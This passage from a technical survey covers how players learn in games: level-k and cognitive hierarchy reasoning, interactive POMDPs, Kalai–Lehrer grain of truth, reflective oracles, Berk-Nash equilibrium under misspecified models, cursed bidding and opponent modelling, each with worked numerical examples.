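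Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, study this problem for players who learn about both chance and their opponents. They argue that Nash equilibrium without a common prior is the resting point of a learning process only under quite restrictive assumptions, because the players have to learn one another's strategies without learning the odds of chance events. The published version, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), cites a model by Spector in which players don't observe payoffs, since they would otherwise learn the true odds.

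Such cases may still exist. The child might have learned how each type of father throws by watching other families, where the proportion of indulgent fathers was different. But a modeller who uses equilibrium for players with incorrect priors has to give some explanation of this kind. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine say only that the concept needs a more careful justification than it usually gets, which seems fair.

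The objection applies equally to weak hypergame equilibria, which also assume that a player knows which equilibrium of her own game the others will play. Sasaki and Kijima acknowledge that common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality implies only that players choose rationalizable actions.

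## Modelling a player who is modelling you

A player who tries to predict the others' choices runs into a regress like the one Harsanyi described, because those choices depend on what the others expect her to do. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an example from *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect him to think, but each answer he reaches gives him a reason to change it.

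Computer programs can get stuck in the same way. One program can predict another by running it, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that this fails if the two programs try to predict each other. Each run starts another run, and neither program finishes.

Theorists have two main ways to end this regress. They can stop the reasoning after a fixed number of steps, or they can let players start with many hypotheses about one another and learn from play.

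### Counting steps in the guessing game

Economists call models with a fixed number of steps *level-k* models. The standard example is a guessing game in which each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Everybody guesses 0 in the only equilibrium, but guesses don't fall below 1 until level 10.

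In Rosemarie Nagel's experiments, published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37 and clustered near 33 and 22. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a level-2 player would have done well and a player who guessed 0 would have lost.

One guess is weak evidence of how somebody reasons. In a 2006 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford, 88 people each played 16 two-person guessing games. Of these, 43 people each made guesses that matched a single rule almost exactly in at least seven games. Twenty of the 43 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and three at level 3, and eight played the equilibrium. The other 45 people were harder to classify.

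Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed one assumption in their *cognitive hierarchy* model of 2004. Each player thinks that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in the proportions in which those levels really occur. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the results of many experiments. If the levels follow the bell-like Poisson distribution that they used, the guesses are:

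| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |

For example, the level-2 player in the last column thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of it.

The two models differ on whether reasoning further helps a player. With these shares, level-k players would produce a winning number of about 20, so level 2 would beat level 3. In the cognitive hierarchy the winning number would be about 22, and higher levels would get closer to it because they take more of the other players into account.

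### Planning with nested models

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) applies levels to agents that act repeatedly and observe the world imperfectly. It extends the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the state of the world and keeps updating its probabilities for what that state is. In the extended model, the *interactive POMDP*, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agent and updates those too.

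Their example has two doors, with a prize worth 10 behind one and a tiger behind the other. Ann loses 100 if she opens the tiger's door. She can also pay 1 to listen for a growl, and she hears it from the correct side 85% of the time. On her last turn, opening a door is better than listening only if she is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes her 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and two make her 97% sure.

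Now Bob plays at the same doors, and whenever either player opens one, the game puts the tiger behind a door at random. Ann can hear the doors creak, with 90% accuracy. Suppose Bob opens each door with probability 0.1 per turn. A level-0 Ann treats him as noise that sometimes moves the tiger. After two growls from the left, she is 95% sure the tiger is there, so she opens the right-hand door. A level-1 Ann models Bob's actions, so she can use the creaks. If she heard no creak with the second growl, she is 97% sure and opens the door. If she heard one, she is just under 90% sure and should listen again.

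A level-0 agent assigns probabilities only to states of the world. A level-1 agent also assigns probabilities to level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent to level-1 models, and so on. An agent can also consider simpler models, such as one in which the other agent picks every action equally often. The program solves the models from the bottom up, as Foxabbott and colleagues do for their influence diagrams. With ten models at each level, a level-3 agent has to solve about 1,000 single-agent problems, each of which may be very hard.

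Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept this drawback because an agent may not be able to work out what to do from an equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium strategy doesn't specify how to respond to opponents who don't follow theirs.

### Someone's model is always too simple

In Sákovics's mirage equilibria, each player believes the other's belief hierarchy is one layer shorter than her own, so at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose Ann's hierarchy has *a* layers and Bob's has *b*. Ann is right about Bob only if *b* = *a* − 1, and Bob is right about Ann only if *a* = *b* − 1. These conditions cannot both hold, because *a* would then equal *a* − 2. If both hierarchies have three layers, each player expects the other's to have two, and both are wrong.

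The same holds whenever players assume that everyone else is at a lower level. Each player then has too simple a model of anyone who reasons at least as deeply, so in any pair at least one player is wrong about the other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

How much a wrong model of the other player matters depends on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever the other player does, so a wrong model does no harm. In *matching pennies*, it can make a player lose. Ann and Bob each show one side of a penny. Ann wins 1 if the sides match, Bob wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose a level-0 Ann shows heads. A level-1 Bob then shows tails, a level-2 Ann shows tails, and a level-3 Bob shows heads. If the level-1 Bob meets the level-2 Ann, he loses every time because he expects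 heads.

A mistake about level 0 also carries through to the higher levels. If level-0 players in the guessing game average 60 instead of 50, the correct level-3 guess is 17.8 instead of 14.8. The error shrinks from 10 to about 3 because each level multiplies it by two thirds. If the winning number were four thirds of the average, each level would increase the error by a third until the guesses reached 100. In matching pennies, if the level-0 Ann habitually shows tails instead of heads, the model gets every higher-level choice wrong. A modeller therefore can't count on extra levels to make up for a poor guess about level 0.

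### Learning with a grain of truth

Players who meet repeatedly can each start with a prior over the other's possible strategies and update it after every round, instead of guessing the other's depth of reasoning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this leads towards equilibrium. Their main condition, which they called a *grain of truth*, is that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

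Even a tiny grain of truth in Ann's prior is enough for good predictions. Suppose Bob's strategy doesn't randomise, and Ann gives it a prior probability of 1/1,000. The probability she gives to his whole sequence of moves, given her own, then never falls below 1/1,000. Each time she gives his next move a probability of one half or less, this probability at least halves. Ten such rounds would bring it to 1/1,024 or lower, so there can be at most nine in the whole infinite game. If Bob does randomise, a similar bound limits how far Ann's predictions can stray from the true probabilities.

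Once both players predict well and play best responses to their predictions, their play comes close to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, in which neither could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. The theorem requires the players to see each other's actions, know their own payoffs and value later rounds less than earlier ones. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or know that the other is rational.

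*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that meets the grain of truth condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. One strategy has no fixed round, so it never defects first. For any prior over this set, the best response is also in the set, because a player should cooperate until she thinks the other is likely to defect soon. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

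This breaks if the set also includes *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose Ann has defected, and Bob has defected in reply. Bob may have given up on her for good, or he may be playing tit-for-tat. If she cooperates once more, she gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, but a tit-for-tat Bob will then cooperate again, and she can earn 3 per round instead of 1. If each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, that gain is worth 18 to her, so she should cooperate if she gives tit-for-tat a probability above 1/18. But no strategy in the set cooperates right after the other player has defected, so neither player's prior allows for an opponent who would do this.

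### Nachbar's objection

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, in a large class of repeated games, players cannot simultaneously consider a rich set of strategies, learn to predict all of them, and have their own best responses included in the set that the other player considers.

Repeated matching pennies, in which Ann wins a round if the two coins match, illustrates the core of the argument. Suppose Ann's prior covers a set of strategies that Bob might use, she would learn to predict any of them, and she plays her best strategy given that prior. Bob could then play the *contrary strategy*, which in each round shows the side that Ann's strategy is less likely to show, or heads if the two are equally likely. Ann would win at most half of the rounds on average. But the contrary strategy never randomises, so if it were in her set, she would learn to predict it and win almost every round. Her set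 therefore can't include it.

If Ann's strategy doesn't randomise, the contrary strategy is no stranger than hers, because it is hers with heads and tails swapped. If Ann and Bob consider equally rich sets of strategies, then for every strategy Bob thinks Ann might play, Ann thinks Bob might play the swapped version. Her prior excludes the swapped version of her best strategy, so Bob's prior must exclude her best strategy, which is the one she actually plays.

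The same argument applies if Ann considers every strategy that a computer program could carry out. If a program could carry out her best response, another program in her set could run it and do the opposite. So no program can carry out her best response. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

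Adding Ann's best response to Bob's set doesn't solve the problem, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. Bob's new prior changes his own best response, which may now fall outside Ann's set. Adding it to her set changes her best response, and so on. The set has to contain its own best responses from the start.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues constructed a large set with this property. Their main tool is an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step. Programs can ask this one whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. That program may consult the same oracle, so some questions depend on the oracle's own answers. It is a *reflective oracle* if it always answers yes when the probability is above *p* and no when it is below *p*. If the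 probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer false. If it always said no, the program would always output 1, and that answer would be false too. The only consistent oracle says yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

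Ann can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails. Suppose that, given her beliefs and the rounds so far, heads is worth 0.7 to her and tails 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. It is, so she shows heads. If heads and tails were worth the same to her, the probability would be exactly one half and the oracle might answer at random, making her choice random too. Players who always choose a best option can therefore end up playing the random strategies that an equilibrium of matching pennies requires.

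The set consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including everything an ordinary program can do. Averaging these strategies, weighted by a prior, gives another strategy in the set, and a best response to that prior is also in the set. Each player therefore gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, which is the grain of truth condition.

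Nachbar's argument still holds, so the contrary strategy cannot be in the set. A program that tried to follow it would have to query the oracle about which side Ann is more likely to show. When her probability of heads is exactly one half, the oracle can answer at random, and the program then shows a random side instead of a predictable one.

No ordinary program can calculate the oracle's answers. If one could, the self-contradicting program could calculate the answer about itself instead of querying the oracle, then do the opposite with certainty, so no consistent answer would exist. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answers, although nobody can tell at any point how close the guesses are. The program checks a provisional list of answers for consistency, extends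 it one question at a time, and goes back when it finds no consistent extension.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues took Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to apply directly to players who consider this set. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary set of strategies. They prove it for repeated games that the players know.

Their players also have to share one oracle, which is a strong assumption. In the game where Ann and Bob each yield or push, one reflective oracle may give the equilibrium in which only Ann pushes, and another the one in which only Bob does. If Ann and Bob consulted different oracles, both might push. Sharing an oracle therefore partly takes the place of the classical assumption that the equilibrium is common knowledge.

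The players also have to know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Ann keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two rounds in three. She could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of Ann's pattern. But each thinks that changing their routine would very probably mean earning nothing from then on, so neither tries. The players never reach an equilibrium, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

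The remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Players then try actions that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that when players do this in any computable game, each player's strategy comes within ε of a best response with probability approaching 1.

### Agents that predict themselves

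All these players treat their own strategy as separate from the world they are trying to predict. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Each hypothesis their *embedded* agents consider is a complete universe that includes the agent itself, so an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The prior favours universes that a short program can describe. Describing two similar agents takes a shorter program than describing two different ones, so an agent starts out treating its own behaviour as evidence of what others will do.

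Believing that the other player's choice depends on yours can change your best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability 0.8 if she does and 0.2 if she doesn't. Cooperating gives her an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting gives her 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. She cooperates, even though defecting gives a higher payoff against either of Bob's choices. If she thought that Bob's choice was independent of hers, she would defect.

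Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperating. *Causal decision theory* considers only what an action causes, and Ann's choice doesn't cause Bob's, so it recommends defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential answer is the rational one for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. Their theorems assume this philosophical position and do not prove it.

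They prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. These beliefs match the real similarities between the agents only under further conditions. To provide the grain of truth, they define a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a prediction method that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same method. They prove that one exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. If Ann is such an agent and overestimates her similarity to Bob, she will cooperate while he defects, losing a point each round until his choices change her mind.

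## Mistaken models that experience does not correct

Kalai and Lehrer's players learn to predict one another because each gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. But a player can settle into behaviour that her own experience gives her no reason to change. This can happen even if her hypotheses include the truth, because she may never see the evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. It can also happen if she has a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth, because then no amount of evidence can lead her to it.

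### Errors about moves that nobody makes

In a *self-confirming equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about how the others play, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Her beliefs about what the others would do at points that play never reaches can be wrong, whereas a Nash equilibrium also requires her strategy to be a best response to what they would really do there.

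Suppose Ann can stop or pass. If she passes, Bob can stop or pass. If both pass, the game ends. If either stops, Carol chooses left or right without knowing which of them stopped.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pass** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Someone stops, Carol goes left** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Someone stops, Carol goes right** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Ann expects Carol to go right, and Bob expects her to go left. Each therefore expects 0 from stopping and 1 from passing, so both pass. Carol never gets to move, so nobody sees anything that contradicts their beliefs, although at least one of Ann and Bob must be wrong. If Carol would go left, Ann gets 1 each time when she could get 3 by stopping.

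This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. Let *ℓ* be the probability that Carol would go left. Ann is willing to pass only if 3*ℓ* is at most 1, so *ℓ* can be at most 1/3. Bob is willing to pass only if 3(1 − *ℓ*) is at most 1, so *ℓ* must be at least 2/3. No value of *ℓ* satisfies both. (If Carol could see who had stopped, she could plan to go right after Ann and left after Bob, and passing would be a Nash equilibrium.)

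The example needs three players. Suppose only Ann and Bob are playing, and Ann is wrong about what Bob would do at a point that play never reaches. The modeller can change Bob's strategy at that point to match her belief. This doesn't affect the outcome, so Bob's payoff stays the same. Doing the same for Bob's beliefs about Ann produces a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome. In the three-player game, Ann and Bob have different beliefs about Carol's strategy, so the modeller can't match it to both.

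Leike and colleagues' two matching pennies players are stuck for a similar reason. Each kept to a routine for fear of losing everything by changing it. Ann could discover her mistake by stopping once.

### The best fit among wrong hypotheses

Trying new actions is not enough for a player whose model is misspecified. Suppose a coin is fair, but Ann is sure that it lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that, in cases like this, Bayesian updating leads to the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the truth. If q(y) is the true probability of an observation y and q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ, the divergence is

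Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / q_θ(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is 0.020 for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.087 for 0.3, the next best. After 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, the odds on 0.6 against 0.3 are almost 800 times what they were at the start. Ann becomes nearly certain that the coin favours heads.

A coin lands the same way whatever Ann does, but in most problems what a player observes depends on how she acts. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, therefore weight the divergence by how often the player takes each action:

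K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

Here σ(x) is the probability that she takes action x under her strategy σ, Q(y | x) is the true probability that she then observes y, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability of that observation under θ. In a game, Q also depends on the other players' strategies.

A strategy profile is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if each player's strategy is a best response given her beliefs, and her beliefs give positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has one under mild conditions on the hypotheses. If every player's hypotheses include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the data also determine what each player should predict for every action, including those she never takes, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

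Their main example, which goes back to Nyarko (1991), is a monopolist who charges either 2 or 10 and has no costs. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns him 68 and the high price 20. He believes that sales equal *a* − *b* × price, plus random noise with variance 1. The true averages correspond to *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, but he is sure that *a* is between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5.

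If he always charged 2, the only one of his hypotheses that would fit average sales of 34 is *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. He would then expect to sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so he would switch. If he always charged 10, the hypotheses that fit average sales of 2 would all have *b* between 3.1 and 3.5. Under any of them, he would expect to sell at least 26.8 units at the low price and earn at least 53.6, so he would switch back.

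The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is therefore a mixture, in which he charges 10 one time in 36. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, K is half the average squared gap between true and predicted mean sales. For three of his hypotheses, it works out as follows:

| Hypothesis | Predicted sales at 2 (truth: 34) | Predicted sales at 10 (truth: 2) | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 40, *b* = 3 | 34 | 10 | 0.889 |
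| *a* = 40, *b* = 10/3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 0.519 |
| *a* = 40, *b* = 3.5 | 33 | 5 | 0.611 |

The middle hypothesis fits best of all those he considers. Under it, both prices earn 66.7, so he is willing to use both.

His actual average revenue is (35 × 68 + 20)/36, which is also 66.7. It matches his expectation exactly because, at the best-fitting *b*, his errors at the two prices cancel out when weighted by price and by how often he charges each. His sales at the high price average almost five standard deviations below his prediction, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses he started with, and the others fit even worse.

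A misspecified model can also fit perfectly. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) discusses an overconfident worker studied by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack. Her output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. Suppose her ability and the return are both 1, but she is sure that her ability is 2. If her payoff is output minus *e*²/2, where *e* is her effort, her best effort equals the return she believes in. She starts with the right belief about the return and chooses an effort of 1, which is optimal. Her output averages 2, although she expected 3, so she concludes that the return is 2/3 and reduces her effort to 2/3. Her output then averages 1.67, which lowers her estimate to 0.625. She ends up at an effort of 0.618, where her output averages 1.618, as she now expects. Learning has moved her away from the optimal effort, and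 further observations at 0.618 will not move her back.

Some misspecified models still lead to optimal choices. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers under a progressive tax, neither of whom realises that the marginal rate rises with income. One thinks the tax is a fixed share of income. She learns her average rate, which is lower than her marginal rate, and works too much. The other fits a straight line relating her tax bills to her income. If the shocks to her income are normally distributed, the slope of the line equals her expected marginal rate, and she works the optimal amount.

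### Fitting the data to the wrong diagram

A modeller who uses Berk-Nash equilibrium has to choose each player's hypotheses. Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, instead derives an agent's beliefs from a causal diagram, represented as a Bayesian network. The agent fills in the table at each node with true long-run frequencies and multiplies the tables to get a joint distribution. Every table is accurate, so any error comes from the arrows. Adding unnecessary arrows to the true diagram never distorts beliefs, but removing or reversing arrows can.

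*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) describes a dieter who can take a supplement. She is healthy half the time whether or not she takes it. A chemical in her blood is abnormal only when she is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true diagram therefore has arrows to the chemical from both the supplement and her health. She believes instead that the supplement affects the chemical, which in turn affects her health.

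Suppose being healthy for a week is worth 1 to her, the supplement costs 1/3 a week, and she has taken it in 50 weeks out of 100:

| | Normal chemical, healthy | Normal chemical, unhealthy | Abnormal chemical, unhealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Took the supplement** | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **Did not take it** | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The chemical was normal in 75 weeks, and she was healthy in 50 of them, or two thirds. She was never healthy when it was abnormal. Taking the supplement guarantees a normal reading, so she thinks it gives her a 2/3 chance of being healthy. Without it, the reading is normal half the time, so she puts her chance at 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The apparent benefit of 1/3 equals the cost, so she is content to go on taking it half the time, which wastes 1/6 a week on average.

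Spiegler calls this a *personal equilibrium*, in which every action the agent takes is best according to her diagram when it is fitted to the data her own actions produce. An equilibrium is needed because her beliefs depend on how often she takes the supplement. If she takes it with probability *q*, its apparent benefit is 1/(2(1 + *q*)), which falls as *q* rises because more of her unhealthy weeks have a normal reading. For a cost *k* between 1/4 and 1/2, she takes it with probability (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*). If it costs less than 1/4, she always takes it, and if it costs more than 1/2, she never does.

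She wrongly assumes that once she knows the reading, she can learn nothing more about her health from whether she took the supplement. But the table shows that in weeks with a normal reading, she was always healthy if she had not taken the supplement and healthy only half the time if she had. A reversed arrow alone does not necessarily lead to worse choices. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) describes a parent who believes that online exposure affects an adolescent's mental health, when in fact the mental health affects the exposure. Because he is right about what his own action directly affects, he chooses as he would with the true diagram.

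The dieter is also right on average. She expects to be healthy in 2/3 of the weeks with the supplement and 1/3 of those without it, which comes to half of all weeks, the true proportion. *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* proves that average estimates are always correct exactly when the agent's diagram directly connects any two variables that it shows as causes of a third. The dieter's diagram meets this condition because no variable in it has two causes.

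She would discover her mistake if she compared the weeks with and without the supplement, since she was healthy in 25 of 50 weeks either way. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that the example depends on her following her diagram dogmatically and never making this comparison. Spiegler suggests two reasons why people may not make it: a causal model draws their attention to some correlations and not others, and data on the direct relationship may be hard to get. The second reason is more convincing for a disease that takes decades to appear than for a diet.

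### Ignoring what other players know

In the same way, players can neglect a dependence in other people's behaviour. In a *cursed equilibrium*, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced in 2005, players underestimate how much the others' actions depend on their private information. A *fully cursed* player knows how often the others take each action but thinks their actions don't depend on what they know. In Philippe Jehiel's *analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, also from 2005, each player sorts situations into classes and expects the others to behave in every situation as they do on average across its class. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, when players observe everything after each round, these equilibria are the Berk-Nash equilibria of players who think that, within each class, the others' actions are independent of the state of the world. Full cursedness is the case in which each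 class consists of the situations that a player can't tell apart using her own information.

Suppose Ann is the only bidder in an auction. Bob sets a secret reserve price equal to what the object is worth to him, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If Ann bids at least the reserve, she gets the object and pays her bid. The object is worth 20 more to her than to Bob, but she doesn't learn its quality until after the auction.

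A bid of *x* wins with probability *x*/100. It wins only objects worth *x* or less to Bob, which are worth 20 + *x*/2 to Ann on average. Her expected profit is therefore *x*(20 − *x*/2)/100, so she should bid 20.

A fully cursed Ann thinks she learns nothing about quality from winning. An average object is worth 70 to her, so she maximises *x*(70 − *x*)/100 and bids 35. The objects she wins are worth only 37.5 on average. Fudenberg (2024) describes this kind of error as ignoring what winning an auction implies.

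Now suppose Ann sorts objects into two classes, those worth less than 70 to her and the rest. She understands that Bob accepts low bids only for objects in the lower class, but she treats everything in that class as equally likely to be for sale. These objects are worth 45 to her on average, so she bids 22.5.

If Ann is fully cursed but sees the quality only of objects she wins, her bid affects what she learns. Suppose she starts by bidding 20. The objects she wins are worth 30 on average, and she takes this for the average of all objects, so she bids 15. She then wins objects worth 27.5 on average and bids 13.75. As she keeps adjusting, her bid settles at 13.33.

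| Ann's model | Bid | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 2.00 |
| Two classes | 22.5 | 1.97 |
| Fully cursed, sees only what she wins | 13.33 | 1.78 |
| Fully cursed, sees every object | 35 | 0.88 |

The two fully cursed bidders have the same wrong model, but one bids too much and the other too little because they see different data. To predict the direction of a mistake, a modeller therefore needs to know what the player observes as well as what she believes. Ann's two classes, by contrast, describe Bob's behaviour only crudely but barely reduce her payoff.

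### Whether behaviour settles

If a player's actions settle down, they settle on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but learning can move players away from some of these equilibria. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 that players who start with nearly the right beliefs for an action reliably settle on it if and only if it is the only best choice under every belief that fits the data it produces.

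The monopolist has no such action, and his price never settles. He charges the low price until he is convinced that the high one would earn more, tries it, is disappointed and goes back. The proportion of the time he charges 10 still converges to 1/36. Esponda and Pouzo prove this by approximating the proportion with a continuous path that rises when the high price looks better and falls when the low one does.

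Beliefs can fail to settle even when the player only observes. Suppose Ann watches repeated tosses of a fair coin, which she thinks lands heads with probability either 0.25 or 0.75. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Over time that difference takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so Ann will keep switching forever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

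A tiny error can also lead to a completely wrong belief. Suppose Ann wants to know whether her talent is 0.2 or 0.4, and it is 0.2. If she puts effort *e* into a task, she succeeds with probability *e* × talent + 0.11, but she thinks the last number is 0.10. With an effort of 1, she succeeds 31% of the time, which is close to the 30% she expects if her talent is low and far from the 50% she expects if it is high. But the surer she becomes, the less effort she puts into finding out. With an effort of 0.05, she succeeds 12% of the time, which is exactly what she expects if her talent is high, and more than the 11% she expects if it is low. Her results at low effort therefore lead her away from the belief that her talent is low and support the belief that it is high. Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii proved in 2023 that people in this position end up certain of the highest talent they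 consider possible, whatever the truth and however small the error.

*Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) gives a criterion for determining people's long-run beliefs, even when they learn from one another's choices and misread them in different ways. Its applications include partisan bias, overreaction to news and level-*k* reasoning. Bohren and Hauser's *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* shows that a misspecified model amounts to a rule for revising beliefs combined with a forecast of one's own future beliefs. Two people may react to news in the same way but expect to react differently, and so disagree about how much to pay for it.

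These results assume that players never question their models. Esponda and Pouzo consider this natural for a bias that a person doesn't notice, but many people know that their models are approximations. Whether a player who checked her model would reject it depends on the data her actions produce. The monopolist could see the mismatch almost as soon as he charged the high price. The overconfident worker would see no mismatch at her settled effort of 0.618. To find one, she would have to go back to an effort of 1, where her output averages 2 but she now expects 1.85. Esponda and Pouzo refer readers to a 2025 review by Bohren and Hauser, *Misspecified Models in Learning and Games*, on the question of which wrong models last.

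### When the wrong model earns more

When people act alone, a mistaken model can die out because people with better models earn more. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) reports that, in single-agent problems, people with a correct model do at least as well in the long run as people with a wrong one, unless the data cannot distinguish between their hypotheses. But in games, a mistake can also change what the other players do.

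He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study populations whose members meet in pairs, fit their models to the data and play best responses. A new model can spread if the people who use it earn more than those who use the established one. In one application, two firms may misjudge how strongly price responds to output.

In a simple version, the mistake can raise the profit of the player who makes it. Ann and Bob each choose how much to produce at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose Ann is sure that the price falls by only half a point for each extra unit, and estimates the price at zero output from the prices she sees. In equilibrium, she produces 6, Bob produces 3 and the price is 3. She concludes that the price is 7.5 minus half of total output, which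 is correct at the output she sees. Under this belief, 6 is her best response to Bob's 3. She earns 18 and Bob earns 9.

Ann gains only because Bob cuts his output in response. If he produced 4 whatever she did, her model would lead her to produce 5.33 and earn 14.2, less than the 16 she would earn with the correct model. She also could not just pretend to be mistaken, because once Bob is producing 3, a firm that knew the truth would want to cut its output to 4.5.

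He and Libgober give conditions under which a wrong model can displace a correct one only if it leaves something to estimate, as Ann's does. They also find that newcomers with a wrong model may do well against the established population only once they are numerous, because the newcomers' beliefs depend on whom they meet.

If Bob makes the same mistake as Ann, each produces 4.8, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.5. With Ann's profit first, the four cases are:

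| | Bob has the correct model | Bob has the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann has the correct model** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Ann has the wrong model** | 18, 9 | 11.5, 11.5 |

Each firm earns more with the wrong model, whichever model the other has, but when both have the wrong model, both earn less than if both had the correct one. The choice of model is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although neither firm knows that it is making this choice.

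## How learning agents model their opponents

The learners in the previous examples estimate demand, talent or the quality of an object. A program that plays against others also has to predict what they will do, and its designer decides in advance which kinds of opponent it can represent. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action or its current goal. They trace the subject back to the beginnings of game theory, when modelling an opponent was a way to compute equilibria. Early chess programs assumed an opponent who never makes a mistake instead of modelling the real one. Researchers later noticed that a program could do better by knowing which mistakes real players make.

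### Counting past actions

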